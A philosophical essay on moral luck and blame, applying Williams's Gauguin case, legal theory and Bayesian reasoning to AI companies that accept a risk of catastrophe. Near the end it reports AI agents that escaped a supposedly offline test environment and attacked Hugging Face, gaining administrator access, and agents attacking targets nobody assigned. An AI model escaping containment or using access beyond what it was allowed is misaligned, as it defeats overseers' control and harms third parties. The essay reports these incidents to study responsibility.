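Anyone who denies that luck in results affects blame must also decide whether luck in circumstances and character does, since a strict control principle would leave nobody to blame for anything. Moore starts from the premise that people are blameworthy for some things. He concludes that luck must sometimes affect blame, and that if it does so anywhere, it does so in results too. He sums this up as "Luck is luck." Gardner considers this a much better argument than the one from guilt. Hartman accepts the conclusion but objects that the slogan only restates it, because the dispute is about whether different kinds of luck should count in the same way.

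Hartman argues by analogy, using three assassins who have each planned a murder. Sneezy has a sneezing fit and can't fire. Off-Target fires, but the bullet hits a bird. Bullseye kills the victim. Most people who deny that luck in results affects blameworthiness accept that luck in circumstances does, so Hartman thinks they should say that Off-Target is more blameworthy than Sneezy, even though Sneezy would have fired if not for her allergy. Off-Target and Bullseye are alike in much the same ways as Sneezy and Off-Target. In each pair, the assassins' states of mind are nearly identical, luck is the main difference between them, and what one of them brought about depended on her own choice. Hartman takes these similarities as evidence that luck in results can also affect how blameworthy someone is.

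Suppose it is wrong to help build an AI system with a 5% chance of causing mass death, and consider four equally able researchers who know the risk:

- Anna works for the company whose system kills people.
- Ben does the same job at the company whose system works.
- Clara signed a contract to work with Ben, but her visa fell through.
- David would have taken the same job, but no company ever made him an offer.

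Anna and Ben differ only in the result, while Ben differs from Clara and David in circumstances. By Hartman's reasoning, if Ben is more blameworthy than Clara, we have some reason to think Anna is more blameworthy than Ben.

In what may be the best reply, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dana Nelkin says it isn't obvious that Off-Target is more blameworthy than Sneezy. Likewise, Clara had made her decision and signed the contract, so she may be about as blameworthy as Ben. Ben does seem more blameworthy than David, who never made such a decision. But Ben and David differ far more than Ben and Anna, who made the same decision and did the same work. The comparison with David therefore makes it plausible that luck in circumstances affects blame, but it is little evidence that luck in results does. Clara's case is a closer parallel, but she and Ben may not differ in blame.

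Eduardo Rivera-López would accept moral luck only where we couldn't hold people responsible without it. If luck in circumstances cancelled blame, Ben could always say that he was unlucky to get the offer. But we can ignore the results and still blame both Anna and Ben for what they did. Hartman objects that this assumes we should allow as little moral luck as possible, which his side denies. He also says that anyone who thinks blame depends only on people's free actions needs an argument for it as well as an intuition. That is a fair demand, though Enoch and Talbert both try to meet it, with the examples of the basketball coach and the assassins.

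Zimmerman doesn't need to draw a line between luck in results and luck in circumstances, because he thinks neither affects how blameworthy someone is. In his view, David is as blameworthy as Ben. But perhaps there is no fact about what David would have done, only a probability. Zimmerman suggests that if a would-be killer was 99% likely to have gone through with a murder, then either he is 99% as responsible as the actual killer, or there is a 99% chance that he is just as responsible. In *Moral Luck Defended*, Hanna (2012) finds the first option absurd, because it would make David nearly as blameworthy as Ben until he received an offer and turned it down. He would then clear himself by not doing what he probably would have done.

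Hanna also describes Jimmy, who has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. Jimmy knows he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he avoids doing so. If people are as blameworthy as they would have been in other circumstances, Jimmy is as culpable as someone who broke the promise, even though he is taking care to keep it. Zimmerman's defenders could limit the principle to circumstances that a person can't control. But then Jimmy would become culpable if the restaurant closed down, because he could no longer choose whether to drive past it while it was open. A researcher who ignores every recruiter because she knows she could never refuse a huge salary is in a similar position, and she deserves some credit for knowing her weakness.

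Jenny, whose utopian upbringing left her unable to resist tyranny, is a different kind of counterexample because she has taken no precautions. Hanna argues that people are culpable when they fail to respond properly to reasons, and Jenny has no strong reason to prepare for anything like Nazi rule. David has more reason to prepare, since an AI researcher could plausibly get an offer next month. If he has never thought about what he would say, that might be a fault, but a much smaller one than taking the job.

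Hartman also argues from the purpose of blame. Charles enjoys gambling but has never been reckless. His wife Jan learns from an angel that if he lost his job, he would gamble away their savings. If Jan blamed him for this now, he would be bewildered, because he thinks such gambling is wrong and has no intention of doing it. People normally blame someone to protest against something in that person's conduct and to invite remorse, but Charles has done nothing for Jan to protest against. The argument is weaker if David openly says that he would take the job. His friends could then sensibly object to his attitude, but it would still be odd to blame him for years of work he never did.

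These cases are good reasons to accept some luck in circumstances, and therefore to give up a strict control principle, but they don't settle whether Anna is more blameworthy than Ben. Hartman thinks people judge the two equally because they confuse a person's moral worth with their moral record. In his view, Anna is no worse a person than Ben, but her record is worse because she is to blame for deaths. His opponents can reply that people mistake a worse record, which Zimmerman calls a greater scope of responsibility, for a greater degree of blame.

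### Responsibilities that outrun control

Margaret Urban Walker thinks the control principle would be a bad one to live by. It suits imaginary "pure" agents, who answer only for what they control, but human "responsibilities outrun control." A good friend, for example, helps with needs that neither friend chose or could have prevented. Walker argues that nobody could depend on pure agents to do their share of caring for people and cleaning up after disasters. The leaders of an AI company would be acting like pure agents if they said, after a catastrophe, that they had controlled only the odds and the rest was somebody else's responsibility.

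Opponents of moral luck can condemn those leaders too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these opponents can require people to minimise the risk of harm and to develop the qualities they will need when things go wrong. They can also say that someone who causes harm has a duty to repair it. They can hold all of this without claiming that the person deserves more blame because the harm occurred.

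Demirtas (2023), in *Responsibility Internalism and Responsibility for AI*, applies a strong form of this view to AI. He argues that the consequences of our actions are irrelevant to our moral responsibility. Since what an AI system does is at best a consequence of what people did, he concludes that nobody is responsible for it. He says people may still justly face punishment, or owe reparations, when AI causes harm. Leaders can also be blameworthy for deciding to release the system, because that is something they do themselves. Walker is right that decent people accept burdens they didn't choose, but those burdens needn't include extra blame.

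### Murder and attempted murder

Criminal law often punishes according to results. In the United States, attempted murder usually brings a lighter sentence than murder, even if the victim survived only because he tripped as the shooter fired. H. L. A. Hart asked why an accident like that should reduce the punishment of someone who may be "equally dangerous and equally wicked." The Model Penal Code, a set of model laws for American states, comes closer to his view by prescribing the same punishment for attempts as for completed crimes, at least for some offences.

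Legal theorists are just as divided. Some want to define every crime as attempting harm or recklessly risking it, so that results wouldn't affect even what a person is guilty of. Others, including Moore and Gardner, think results rightly affect both the offence and the blame. Simester, taking a middle position, thinks murder and attempted murder should remain separate crimes, but that the offenders are equally blameworthy and, other things being equal, deserve the same punishment. As Enoch and Marmor noted, unequal punishment doesn't prove unequal blame. David Lewis compared the lighter punishment of failed attempts to a lottery.

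AI builders who knowingly run a risk are reckless at worst, since they aren't trying to kill anyone. Lamond notes that people are sure a successful killer is culpable and wonder whether someone who tried and failed is less so, whereas with recklessness they are sure that taking an unjustified risk is culpable and wonder whether actual harm makes it worse. Trying to kill someone is seriously wrong even if the chance of success is one in a hundred, but how wrong it is to run a risk depends partly on how big the risk is. A builder who releases a system with a 10% risk therefore has more to justify than one who releases a similar system with a 5% risk.

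The law also treats the lucky much more leniently in cases of recklessness. Attempted murder is a crime, but according to Lamond, recklessly endangering people generally is not. The first company's leaders might therefore face no charge, while the second's could be charged over the deaths. Simester defends this difference without saying that the lucky deserve less blame. He thinks the state should limit what it makes criminal, and that requiring actual harm is a rough way of picking out the more serious risks. This test would be very rough for AI companies, since a company that takes a 5% risk of mass death will usually cause no harm.

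## Bernard Williams on choices that only success can justify

Moore, Otsuka and Lamond all discuss people who took a risk they shouldn't have taken, and ask whether a bad result makes them more blameworthy. Many people who build AI would reject that description, because they think the risk is worth taking and hope events will prove them right. Williams's paper "Moral Luck" is about people in this position, who do something that would ordinarily be wrong for the sake of a project that may fail.

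Williams's main example is a painter called Gauguin, who only loosely resembles the real one. The real Gauguin left his wife and five children in 1885 to pursue painting, as Prospect's *Everyday philosophy* recounts, and later moved to the South Seas. Williams's Gauguin also abandons his family, but he takes their claims on him seriously. He knows that they may suffer badly and goes anyway because he thinks this life will make him a real painter. Nobody can tell beforehand whether he has the gift. Williams claims that only "success itself" could justify a choice like this. If Gauguin fails, he did the wrong thing and has no basis for thinking he was justified, whereas success would give him one.

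### Why no rule could settle it in advance

Williams considers whether a moral rule could have permitted Gauguin to leave. A rule might allow great artists to neglect their families, but Gauguin doesn't yet know whether he is one. Extending the rule to anyone convinced he is a great artist would reward obstinacy and self-delusion. Williams thinks it would be even worse to require that the conviction be reasonable, because he can't see what would make it reasonable, and he doubts that consulting professors of art would. He doesn't think utilitarians can help either. They can say whether it was better that Gauguin left, but that doesn't settle whether he was justified in deciding to go.

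A rule for AI companies has some of the same problems. "You may build dangerous AI if you will make it safe" is no use to founders who don't know whether they will, and changing the condition to "if you are convinced that you will" would excuse the most overconfident company. But requiring reasonable conviction is less absurd here than it was for Gauguin, because a company can measure how its models behave, publish its methods and let outsiders check them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Such evaluators can find out whether the founders have good reasons for their confidence, even though they can't prove that a much more capable system will be safe.

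### Rationality first, morality second

Williams is mostly concerned with whether Gauguin's choice was rational, and turns to morality only near the end. Most decisions, he argues, belong to a series. Someone who invests sensibly and loses money may regret the loss but will rightly invest in the same way next time. Gauguin can't look back like that, because his later outlook depends on the result. If he succeeds, painting gives his life much of its meaning, and he can't deeply regret the decision that led to it. If he fails, the project for which he left his family turns out to be worthless, and he regrets leaving most of all. Success therefore justifies the choice *for him*. Williams limits this claim to gambles that shape what the gambler later finds significant. In *Luck and Identity*, Dan-Cohen calls Gauguin's choice a constitutive decision, one that launched a project that came to define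 him.

Gauguin's success gives his family no reason to stop reproaching him. Williams compared him to a politician who cheats some people to achieve a good result. The people he cheated can properly refuse his justification, even though others may accept it. Nagel concluded that the case doesn't show morality depends on luck, because Gauguin's deepest feelings when he looks back needn't be moral ones. Williams was prepared to accept that success gives Gauguin no *moral* justification. But he thought people who love the paintings have reason to be glad that Gauguin succeeded, and hence that he tried. If they are right to be glad, it is harder to believe that moral value is always supreme.

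In a later postscript, Williams admitted that some of his wording may have encouraged misunderstandings. He still thought that part of the point of morality, as usually conceived, is to provide a shelter against luck. But he now questioned why it matters whether a reaction counts as moral. If everyone hated him, and he hated himself, he couldn't see how it would comfort him to learn that these reactions weren't moral. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, thinks this makes it harder to see what Gauguin gains by succeeding. If it doesn't matter whether a reaction counts as moral, a justification that protects him only from *moral* criticism isn't worth much, especially as his family can still complain.

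### An injured hand and a lack of talent

Suppose Gauguin injures his hand on the way to Tahiti and can never paint again. His family has suffered for nothing, but he will never learn whether he was wrong to go. Williams calls this *extrinsic* luck because the injury came from outside the project, and it leaves the choice neither justified nor refuted. Now suppose he arrives safely, paints for years and turns out to have no great talent. Williams writes that what would prove Gauguin wrong about his project "would not just be that it failed, but that he failed," so this bad *intrinsic* luck does refute the choice.

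Williams counts Gauguin's talent as luck because Gauguin couldn't know whether he had enough of it when he made the decision. Intrinsic luck can also depend partly on other people. Tolstoy's Anna Karenina leaves her husband and son for her lover, Vronsky, and the relationship collapses under the demands placed on it. If Vronsky had died in an accident, her project would have ended without being refuted, but if he had killed himself, the project itself would have failed, even though the act was his.

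Good luck can come from outside too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a case in which Gauguin's work is mediocre but an eccentric critic finds a way to make it appeal to people. That success presumably wouldn't justify Gauguin's choice. Similarly, an AI company might release a badly flawed system that does no harm only because an unrelated power failure shuts it down. Even on Williams's view, a harmless release would justify a company's gamble only if the company's own work made it harmless.

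Ulrike Heuer denies that intrinsic luck exists. In *Luck and Responsibility According to Bernard Williams*, she argues that a success that comes from conditions internal to a project isn't lucky, and that a failure that comes from such conditions isn't just unlucky. Only external luck can cancel responsibility. If she is right, a company whose safety methods failed couldn't put the disaster down to chance, even if it had used the best methods anyone knew. Heuer thinks responsibility depends on how people's actions relate to the exercise of their abilities in their projects, not on blame. The founders could therefore be responsible for the failure even if nobody could fairly accuse them of carelessness.

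### A company that builds AI to make it safe

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes the theory that led to Anthropic's founding. By building AI carefully, publishing its safety methods and attracting talented people with its responsible practices, the company would pressure its competitors to do the same. He calls this a "race to the top," and he thought it could make AI less dangerous overall than it would be without Anthropic. Suppose another company starts with the same theory and things go wrong.

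The clearest intrinsic failure would be if the company's safety methods didn't work. It might train a system as carefully as it knew how, then lose control of it, and many people would die. This would show that the founders couldn't do what they set out to do, just as Gauguin couldn't have if he had lacked talent. The failure would clearly be extrinsic if an earthquake destroyed the company's computers before it had built anything dangerous.

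A disaster caused by a rival is harder to classify. If the founders only wanted to build a safe system of their own, they can call the disaster extrinsic, since nothing they built went wrong. But if they wanted to make the whole industry safer, as Amodei did, it may be an intrinsic failure of their project. Amodei also acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field. If the rival cut corners to catch up, the company helped cause the kind of disaster it was founded to prevent.

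A government might also seize the models and use them to crush its opponents. This looks like outside interference, but founders who expected AI to be enormously powerful should also have expected governments to want it. Whether the seizure counts as extrinsic depends on whether dealing with governments was part of the project. Williams gives no rule for deciding where a project ends, and founders who have failed have a motive to define theirs narrowly.

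A more serious difficulty is that nobody may be able to tell whether the project succeeded. People can look at Gauguin's paintings, but a company that aims to *reduce* a risk succeeds if the risk is lower than it would have been otherwise. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would have been 20% without the company and is 15% with it. If a catastrophe happens, the company has still done what it set out to do. Now suppose the chance would have been only 10% without the company, so the company increased the risk. There is still an 85% chance that no catastrophe happens, in which case the founders will probably celebrate a success even though the company failed.

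### How people at Anthropic justify their work

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk for years at the funder Open Philanthropy, explained in November 2025 why he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He thought the technology Anthropic was developing had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He didn't think the medical and economic benefits currently justified the danger. He thought the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence was that somebody else might do so anyway. He judged the world better off with Anthropic than without it, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He also thought his own work there could do good even if the company as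 a whole did harm.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, defended the same argument in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. He agreed that if every company wanted to slow down and raced only because the others did, joining the race would be wrong in the way that littering is. But he thinks too many competitors don't want to slow down and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. If everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, he expects that progress would slow only slightly and the overall effect would be bad.

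Hinton also said that somebody else would have done his work, but only afterward, to console himself. Carlsmith and Karnofsky make the argument while the outcome is still open, and they give reasons that other people can check. Whether they reasoned well depends on how well they judged the evidence available to them about how competitors would behave, and neither a good outcome nor a catastrophe will change that.

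They also have interests that could affect how they weigh the evidence. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and told Wiblin that he wasn't neutral. Carlsmith decided to accept shares in the company for now, while acknowledging that they could bias him. Their argument may still be right, but these interests are a reason to have it checked by people with nothing to gain.

Another Anthropic researcher, who works on making the models more capable, believes that this work reduces the risk of extinction on balance but sees about a 25% chance that it is a terrible mistake. This person sounds the most like Gauguin, but their defence still rests on the odds, not on success. The work could prove wrong in the fact-relative sense and still be the right choice on the evidence. Whether it is the right choice depends partly on how the possible good compares with the possible harm. If the work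 does good in the other 75% of cases, the good has to be more than a third as large as the harm for the expected benefit to be positive (0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25). It may be that large, but the calculation leaves out whether it is permissible to take this chance with other people's lives.

Amodei comes closest to Williams. In September 2026, he mostly appealed to what people could know when they made their choices. He argued that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless, so Anthropic had looked for a middle way. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about later dangers. He wanted slower progress in 2026 because AI had begun helping to build its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside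 targets that nobody had told them to attack. Someone can change their mind for reasons like these without having been wrong before.

In November, however, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had made many mistakes but that "our track record validates the overall strategy." If he means that the record is evidence the company's methods work, then the record can reasonably influence the next decision. If he means that it proves the founders were right to start the company, he is offering something like Williams's justification. Six years is too early for that, because the catastrophe critics fear would come from systems more capable than today's.

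Amodei also compares Anthropic with other companies. In a CNN interview reported in Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, he said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but called Anthropic a "most responsible player." Even if this is true, it may not be enough, because a company can be more careful than its competitors and still be reckless.

Amodei has a better objection to how critics describe the choice. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the builders' decisions change the odds. This is a fair caution about the example of the two companies, whose 5% risk can look fixed. But the 5% is the risk that remains after both companies have taken their precautions, and Amodei accepts that nobody can reduce the risk to zero. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.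 That commitment depends on what the company believes before the outcome is known, so outsiders can ask now what evidence would change its mind.

### A trustee who gambles with children's money

Gauguin harms a few people he knows whether or not he becomes a great painter, and his success doesn't undo what his family went through. AI builders put everyone at risk, but if they succeed, the catastrophe never happens and nobody has lost anything. Success might therefore seem to justify them better than it justifies Gauguin. People could still complain that the builders had no right to take the risk.

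Williams mentions a closer parallel, though he uses it for another purpose. A trustee invests some children's money in a high-risk strategy. He could rightly take that risk with his own savings, and any profit will go to the children. But Williams says that he isn't entitled to gamble with their money, and that success won't even begin to remove the objection. The leaders of an AI company may sincerely want everyone to share the benefits, but they are risking the lives of people who never agreed to the gamble.

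The trustee would have a better defence if the money was in a failing bank and a risky investment was the best chance of saving some of it. Carlsmith and Karnofsky make essentially this defence when they argue that the danger is coming anyway and that people like them can reduce it. But a trustee who says this has to show that the bank was failing and that no safer investment was available, and a large profit wouldn't prove either.

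The comparison with Gauguin also fails in the worst case. Even after Gauguin succeeds, his wife can tell him that he had no right to leave, and Williams thinks that his success wouldn't oblige her to accept his answer. If AI builders succeed, people who opposed them can likewise object. But if the builders fail as badly as Hubinger and Irving fear, nobody will be left to reproach them, and they won't be alive to feel regret. Any founder who looks back on the gamble will do so in a world where at least some people survived, so the founders' later satisfaction is a poor guide to how big the risk was.

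### Whether success ever justified Gauguin

Many critics deny that success could justify even Gauguin. The usual objection, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that we should ask what he had reason to believe when he left, whether he had any sign of great talent, and what he expected to happen to his family. If he had never painted anything and just felt that he had greatness in him, his decision would have been irrational, however well it turned out. People often defend their actions by pointing to the results, but that doesn't make the results part of the justification. Gratitude for the paintings may also be misplaced. Susan Mendus disagrees with Williams for a different reason. She thinks that even a Gauguin who fails has reason to think it was worth trying.

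According to *On Moral Luck*, Heuer's version of the objection is that Williams's claim is either trivial or incoherent. If Williams means that success makes Gauguin's choice right in the fact-relative sense, the claim is true but trivial, because everyone already accepts that the best bet on the evidence may not be the one that pays off. If he means right in the evidence-relative sense, the claim is incoherent, because paintings that don't exist yet can't change what the evidence supported when Gauguin left.

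Williams therefore seems to need some other kind of justification, and Lang considers six readings of it. The simplest is that the value of the paintings justifies Gauguin. But then it shouldn't matter whether he fails through injury or through lack of talent, since there are no great paintings either way. The reading also doesn't fit Anna, who was never going to produce anything like a great painting. Another reading is that Gauguin is justified by fulfilling himself. Lang replies by imagining a second Gauguin, who only wants to spend his life painting and doesn't care whether the results are good. He could be fulfilled without the success that Williams requires.

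On other readings, a successful Gauguin may be justified in that he doesn't regret his decision all things considered. But Williams's lorry driver feels agent-regret even though he did nothing wrong, so it isn't clear why a justified Gauguin should feel none. Gauguin might also feel no regret because he no longer cares about his family. Lang cites R. Jay Wallace's discussion of a girl who decides to have a baby at fourteen and, because she is so young, raises it in difficult circumstances. She may later love her child too much to regret the decision, but that doesn't show that it was right.

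On the most refined reading Lang finds, success also changes Gauguin's outlook. When he left, the harm to his family troubled him, and nothing had yet vindicated his aim. Looking back as a successful painter, he sees both the aim and the means as justified. Lang then imagines a third Gauguin, who paints badly for years, regrets it, and gradually comes to think that the attempt was worthwhile anyway. His outlook has changed too, but that seems far too easy a way to acquire a justification. Lang thinks Williams doesn't explain which changes of outlook should count. Defenders of ordinary morality can therefore say that Gauguin has merely abandoned it and is still subject to its judgment.

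The founders of AI companies could end up like either painter. A founder whose models helped cure cancer might be unable to wish she had never started. Another whose safety research came to nothing might decide that somebody had to try. Both could be sincere, but neither would have answered someone who asked, before the release, what entitled them to take the risk.

Williams's claim is more convincing when the project changes the people who pursue it. *On Moral Luck* defends Gauguin with the example of well-meaning people who enter a corrupt system. If the system makes them as corrupt as everyone else in it, they can say little in their own defense, and their good intentions hardly help. The same could happen to someone who joins an AI company to make it safer and ends up caring only about winning. But people become corrupt through their own decisions, so there is more to judge than how things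 turned out. Officials take bribes, and a safety researcher might approve tests that she knows are inadequate. Other people can judge each of her decisions on the evidence available when she makes it, whether or not a catastrophe follows.

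## What an outcome reveals about the people who caused it

A safety researcher who approves inadequate tests may be the only person who knows they were inadequate. Outsiders seldom see such decisions, and nobody can directly observe how much someone else cared or what they intended. People therefore infer these things from what they can see, which often includes the result. Norvin Richards, Nicholas Rescher, Judith Jarvis Thomson and Brian Rosebury think this helps to explain why people blame the unlucky more. In their view, a bad result is evidence of fault but doesn't add to it. Philosophers call this the epistemic argument because it concerns what we can know about people.

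Murder is the simplest case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a successful killing is some evidence that the killer had a complete plan and was committed to it. We can usually infer less from a failed attempt, since the shooter may have been just as determined or may have half wanted to miss. Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, suspects that a few would-be murderers blunder half on purpose because the law punishes success more severely. He also suggests that some people who seem merely unlucky when their carelessness ends in disaster may have been slightly more careless than those who got away with it.

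On this account, luck affects a person's reputation but not what they deserve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Richards's remark that a culprit may be "lucky or unlucky in how clear his deserts are." Richards also distinguishes what someone deserves from how others, given what they know, may treat them. Rosebury illustrates this with a jury that rightly acquits a guilty man because the evidence is too weak. The first company's leaders could be in the same position as that man after their successful release, if nobody outside the company knew that they had accepted a 5% risk.

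Rosebury also answers Nagel's case of the parent who left the bath running with a baby in it. Whether or not the baby drowns, the parent took too little care against their own forgetfulness. If the baby dies, that is "negligence multiplied by disaster", and if not, it is "negligence multiplied by nothing much." A parent whose baby drowns feels far worse because horror at the death mixes with self-reproach. But a parent who finds the baby safe has still done something that might have killed it, so even remembering the slip can bring on a cold sweat.

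Rosebury argues that people can be at fault for failing to find things out. They have to take reasonable steps to foresee what their actions will do to others, and they have to do more when the stakes are higher. He thinks this is why people who sincerely believed that Hitler or Stalin was a benefactor of humanity may still be morally culpable, if they could have learned better and didn't try hard enough. He adds that we should be especially suspicious of our own excuses, because we want to believe them. An AI developer who sincerely thought its system was safe might therefore be at fault for not investigating properly. Outsiders could infer very little from a harmless release about whether the developer had investigated properly.

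### A careful developer and a reckless one

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how little an outcome can reveal about the people who caused it. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be careful or reckless. A careful developer's release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a reckless developer's has a 20% chance. Outsiders can see whether a catastrophe happens, but they can't tell which kind of developer it is.

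If there is a catastrophe, the probability that the developer was reckless is

(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.10 / 0.105, or about 95%.

If there isn't, the probability is

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.40 / 0.895, or about 45%.

A catastrophe is strong evidence of recklessness. It is twenty times as likely after a reckless release as after a careful one, so it raises the estimated probability that the developer was reckless from 50% to 95%. A good outcome lowers that probability only to 45%, so anyone who treats a harmless release as proof of care will be wrong nearly half the time. The drop is small because 80% of reckless releases go well, compared with 99% of careful ones.

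In *Luck and the Enigmas of Fate*, Rescher (1994) mentions a man who plays Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers and lives. The odds were in his favour, but Rescher still calls him lucky, because he survived only by chance. Someone who met him the next day without having heard about the game couldn't tell him from a man who never played.

A run of good outcomes is better evidence than a single one. If the developer makes ten releases with the same independent risk each time, and all of them go well, the chance that it is reckless falls to about 11%. The evidence is much weaker if reckless developers run smaller risks. If each of their releases has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 20%, the estimate after ten good outcomes is still about 40%. The calculation also assumes that every release is equally dangerous. AI developers keep making their systems more capable,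 so ten safe releases of weak systems may be weak evidence about the eleventh.

The inference also depends on how common recklessness is among developers. If nine out of ten are careful, the probability that a developer who caused a catastrophe was reckless is only about 69%. "Careful" is also a relative label, since even a 1% risk of mass death may be more than anyone has a right to take.

### Reading the records

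Outsiders can do much better if they see how the developer made its decision. Suppose they obtain its internal records, which show whether it completed all the safety tests it had planned. Suppose also that 90% of careful developers complete them but only 20% of reckless ones do, and that the records tell us nothing else about the chance of catastrophe. The probability that the developer is reckless is then:

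| What the records show | Before the release | After a good outcome | After a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No records available | 50% | 45% | 95% |
| It completed every test | 18% | 15% | 82% |
| It skipped some tests | 89% | 87% | 99% |

If the developer skipped tests, a good outcome lowers the estimated probability that it was reckless by only about two percentage points. Outsiders who read the records before the release would learn little more about the developer's care from the outcome, unless it was a catastrophe. After a catastrophe, even a developer that completed its tests looks reckless, because a fifth of reckless developers also complete them.

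A more thorough investigation could change that. If 90% of careful developers but only 1% of reckless ones could pass it, a developer that passed and then caused a catastrophe would have only an 18% chance of having been reckless. Such an investigation would protect careful developers from unfair blame and expose reckless ones that had been lucky.

Individuals often have no such records to show. Rosebury thinks Gauguin will probably get less sympathy than a blameless lorry driver, because witnesses may be able to confirm that the driver was careful, but nobody can confirm that Gauguin thought honestly about leaving his family. He calls this bad luck in other people's esteem, not in culpability. AI companies are better placed than Gauguin because they can record their estimates, objections and reasons before they release anything. If they choose not to, they can hardly complain when people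 judge them by the result.

### Does the argument explain enough?

As the evidence about a decision improves, its result should matter less as evidence of carelessness. In the example of the two companies, only the results differ, so the catastrophe can't reveal any extra carelessness. Anyone who still thinks the second company's leaders deserve more blame must either be counting the result itself or doubting that the companies were alike. Experiments on how people infer negligence from harm can help distinguish these two explanations. But even if people are inferring negligence, that would explain their reactions without proving that results can't affect blameworthiness.

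Richards extends the argument to luck in circumstances. He thinks people deserve to be judged for what they would have done, and that their actions are often the best evidence of this. Hanna notes that Enoch and Marmor likewise think we hesitate to blame people who never had the chance to do wrong because it is hard to know what they would have done. On this view, David, the researcher who never received an offer, might be as blameworthy as Ben, who took the job, although other people would seldom know enough to say so.

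Thomson imagines two corrupt judges, only one of whom gets the chance to take a bribe. She thinks it would be rank injustice for God to send the one who got the chance to a deeper circle of hell. Hartman, in *Against the Character Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*, objects that she and Rescher make blame depend entirely on character, however a person came by it. He imagines Jim, who has worked hard to acquire every virtue until a neurosurgeon kidnaps him and replaces them all with vices. Jim is now a bad person through no fault of his own. If blame depended only on character, he would deserve as much blame as someone who chose to become vicious.

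This is a good objection to judging people by character alone, but the epistemic argument doesn't have to do that. A catastrophe can be evidence of what a company did on one occasion, such as ignoring a warning, whatever its leaders are generally like. The same reply answers part of the criticism in *The problem of moral luck* (Schinkel, 2009). Schinkel thinks that people who reduce moral luck to luck in what others find out separate judgments of character too sharply from judgments of acts, and that their idea of character conflicts with common sense and with findings in social psychology. If he is right, one reckless release may be a poor guide to how the same people will behave next time, but the release was still reckless.

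### If nobody is left to judge

If the catastrophe is human extinction, an outsider could in principle be 95% confident that the developer was reckless. This is the strongest evidence against the developer, but nobody would be left to use it. Anyone who judges the founders' gamble, including the founders themselves, will have survived it.

Suppose a thousand planets each have one developer, half of them careful and half reckless. The careful developers kill everyone on 5 of their 500 planets, and the reckless ones kill everyone on 100 of theirs. Of the 895 planets that survive, 400 had a reckless developer. The true rate of extinction was 10.5%, but no surviving planet has an extinction in its history. If people wait for the outcome and then blame only developers who caused an extinction, they will never blame anyone.

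People who judge by results are too lenient with reckless developers who get lucky, but harsh with those who don't. These errors tend to balance when the disasters fall short of extinction. Nobody would survive extinction to judge those who caused it, so people would only ever make the lenient judgments. This is a problem even for those who think results do affect blameworthiness, because on their view the leaders who deserve the most blame would never receive it.

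Philosophers and scientists have debated a related problem in estimating natural risks. *Anthropic shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) points out that people estimate the danger from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars by counting past events, but the count can't include any event that would have prevented observers from existing. ("Anthropic" here refers to the existence of observers, not the company.) However common such events are in the universe, people will always find that their planet has escaped them. The paper therefore concludes that estimates based on observed frequencies are systematically too low.

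*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* disputes this. The paper agrees that we couldn't find in our past a catastrophe that had permanently wiped out life on Earth, but denies that this biases what we infer from the historical record. A simple case gives that view some support. Suppose you wake up and learn that, while you slept, someone pointed a six-chambered revolver at you and pulled the trigger once. The revolver was equally likely to have held one bullet or five. You could only have woken up if you survived, but it would be odd to conclude that your survival is no evidence of how many bullets there were. You had a 5/6 chance of surviving one bullet and a 1/6 chance of surviving five, so you should now be about 83% confident that there was only one.

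Defenders of the shadow could answer that the sleeper existed before the shot, whereas an asteroid billions of years ago would have prevented anyone from ever existing. That difference may matter for natural history, but it makes the sleeper a good model for AI, because people are alive now and will know that they were alive before the release.

The dispute makes little difference to how we judge a developer after a single release. Survivors who count their own survival as evidence put the chance that the developer was reckless at 45%, and survivors who ignore it leave the chance at 50%. After ten such releases without an extinction, the difference is large, with estimates of 11% and 50%. A company that points to a long record without an extinction is therefore relying on a disputed inference and on the assumption that its next system is no more dangerous than its earlier ones.

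Survivors can also look at other evidence. The EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* attributes the effect to events so severe that they leave no observers, now or later. After smaller failures, observers can still read the logs and emails and question the people involved.

### Three small failures in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Cho Hyun-suk, an editor at the South Korean newspaper *JoongAng Ilbo*, recounts that the test environment was supposed to have no internet connection. Without being told to, the agents found a way out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They gained full administrator privileges on one server. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 actions related to the intrusion over four and a half days.

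OpenAI's care did not limit the harm. One of Hugging Face's own AI systems detected the attack and raised the alarm, and the Cyprus Mail reports that neither company knew about the breach at first. The incident is evidence that OpenAI had contained and monitored its agents badly, but that evidence is weaker the more often the same thing would happen to a careful developer. Careful developers test whether their systems can hack, and such tests can go wrong. A developer that never ran them would avoid this kind of accident and might look safer as a result.

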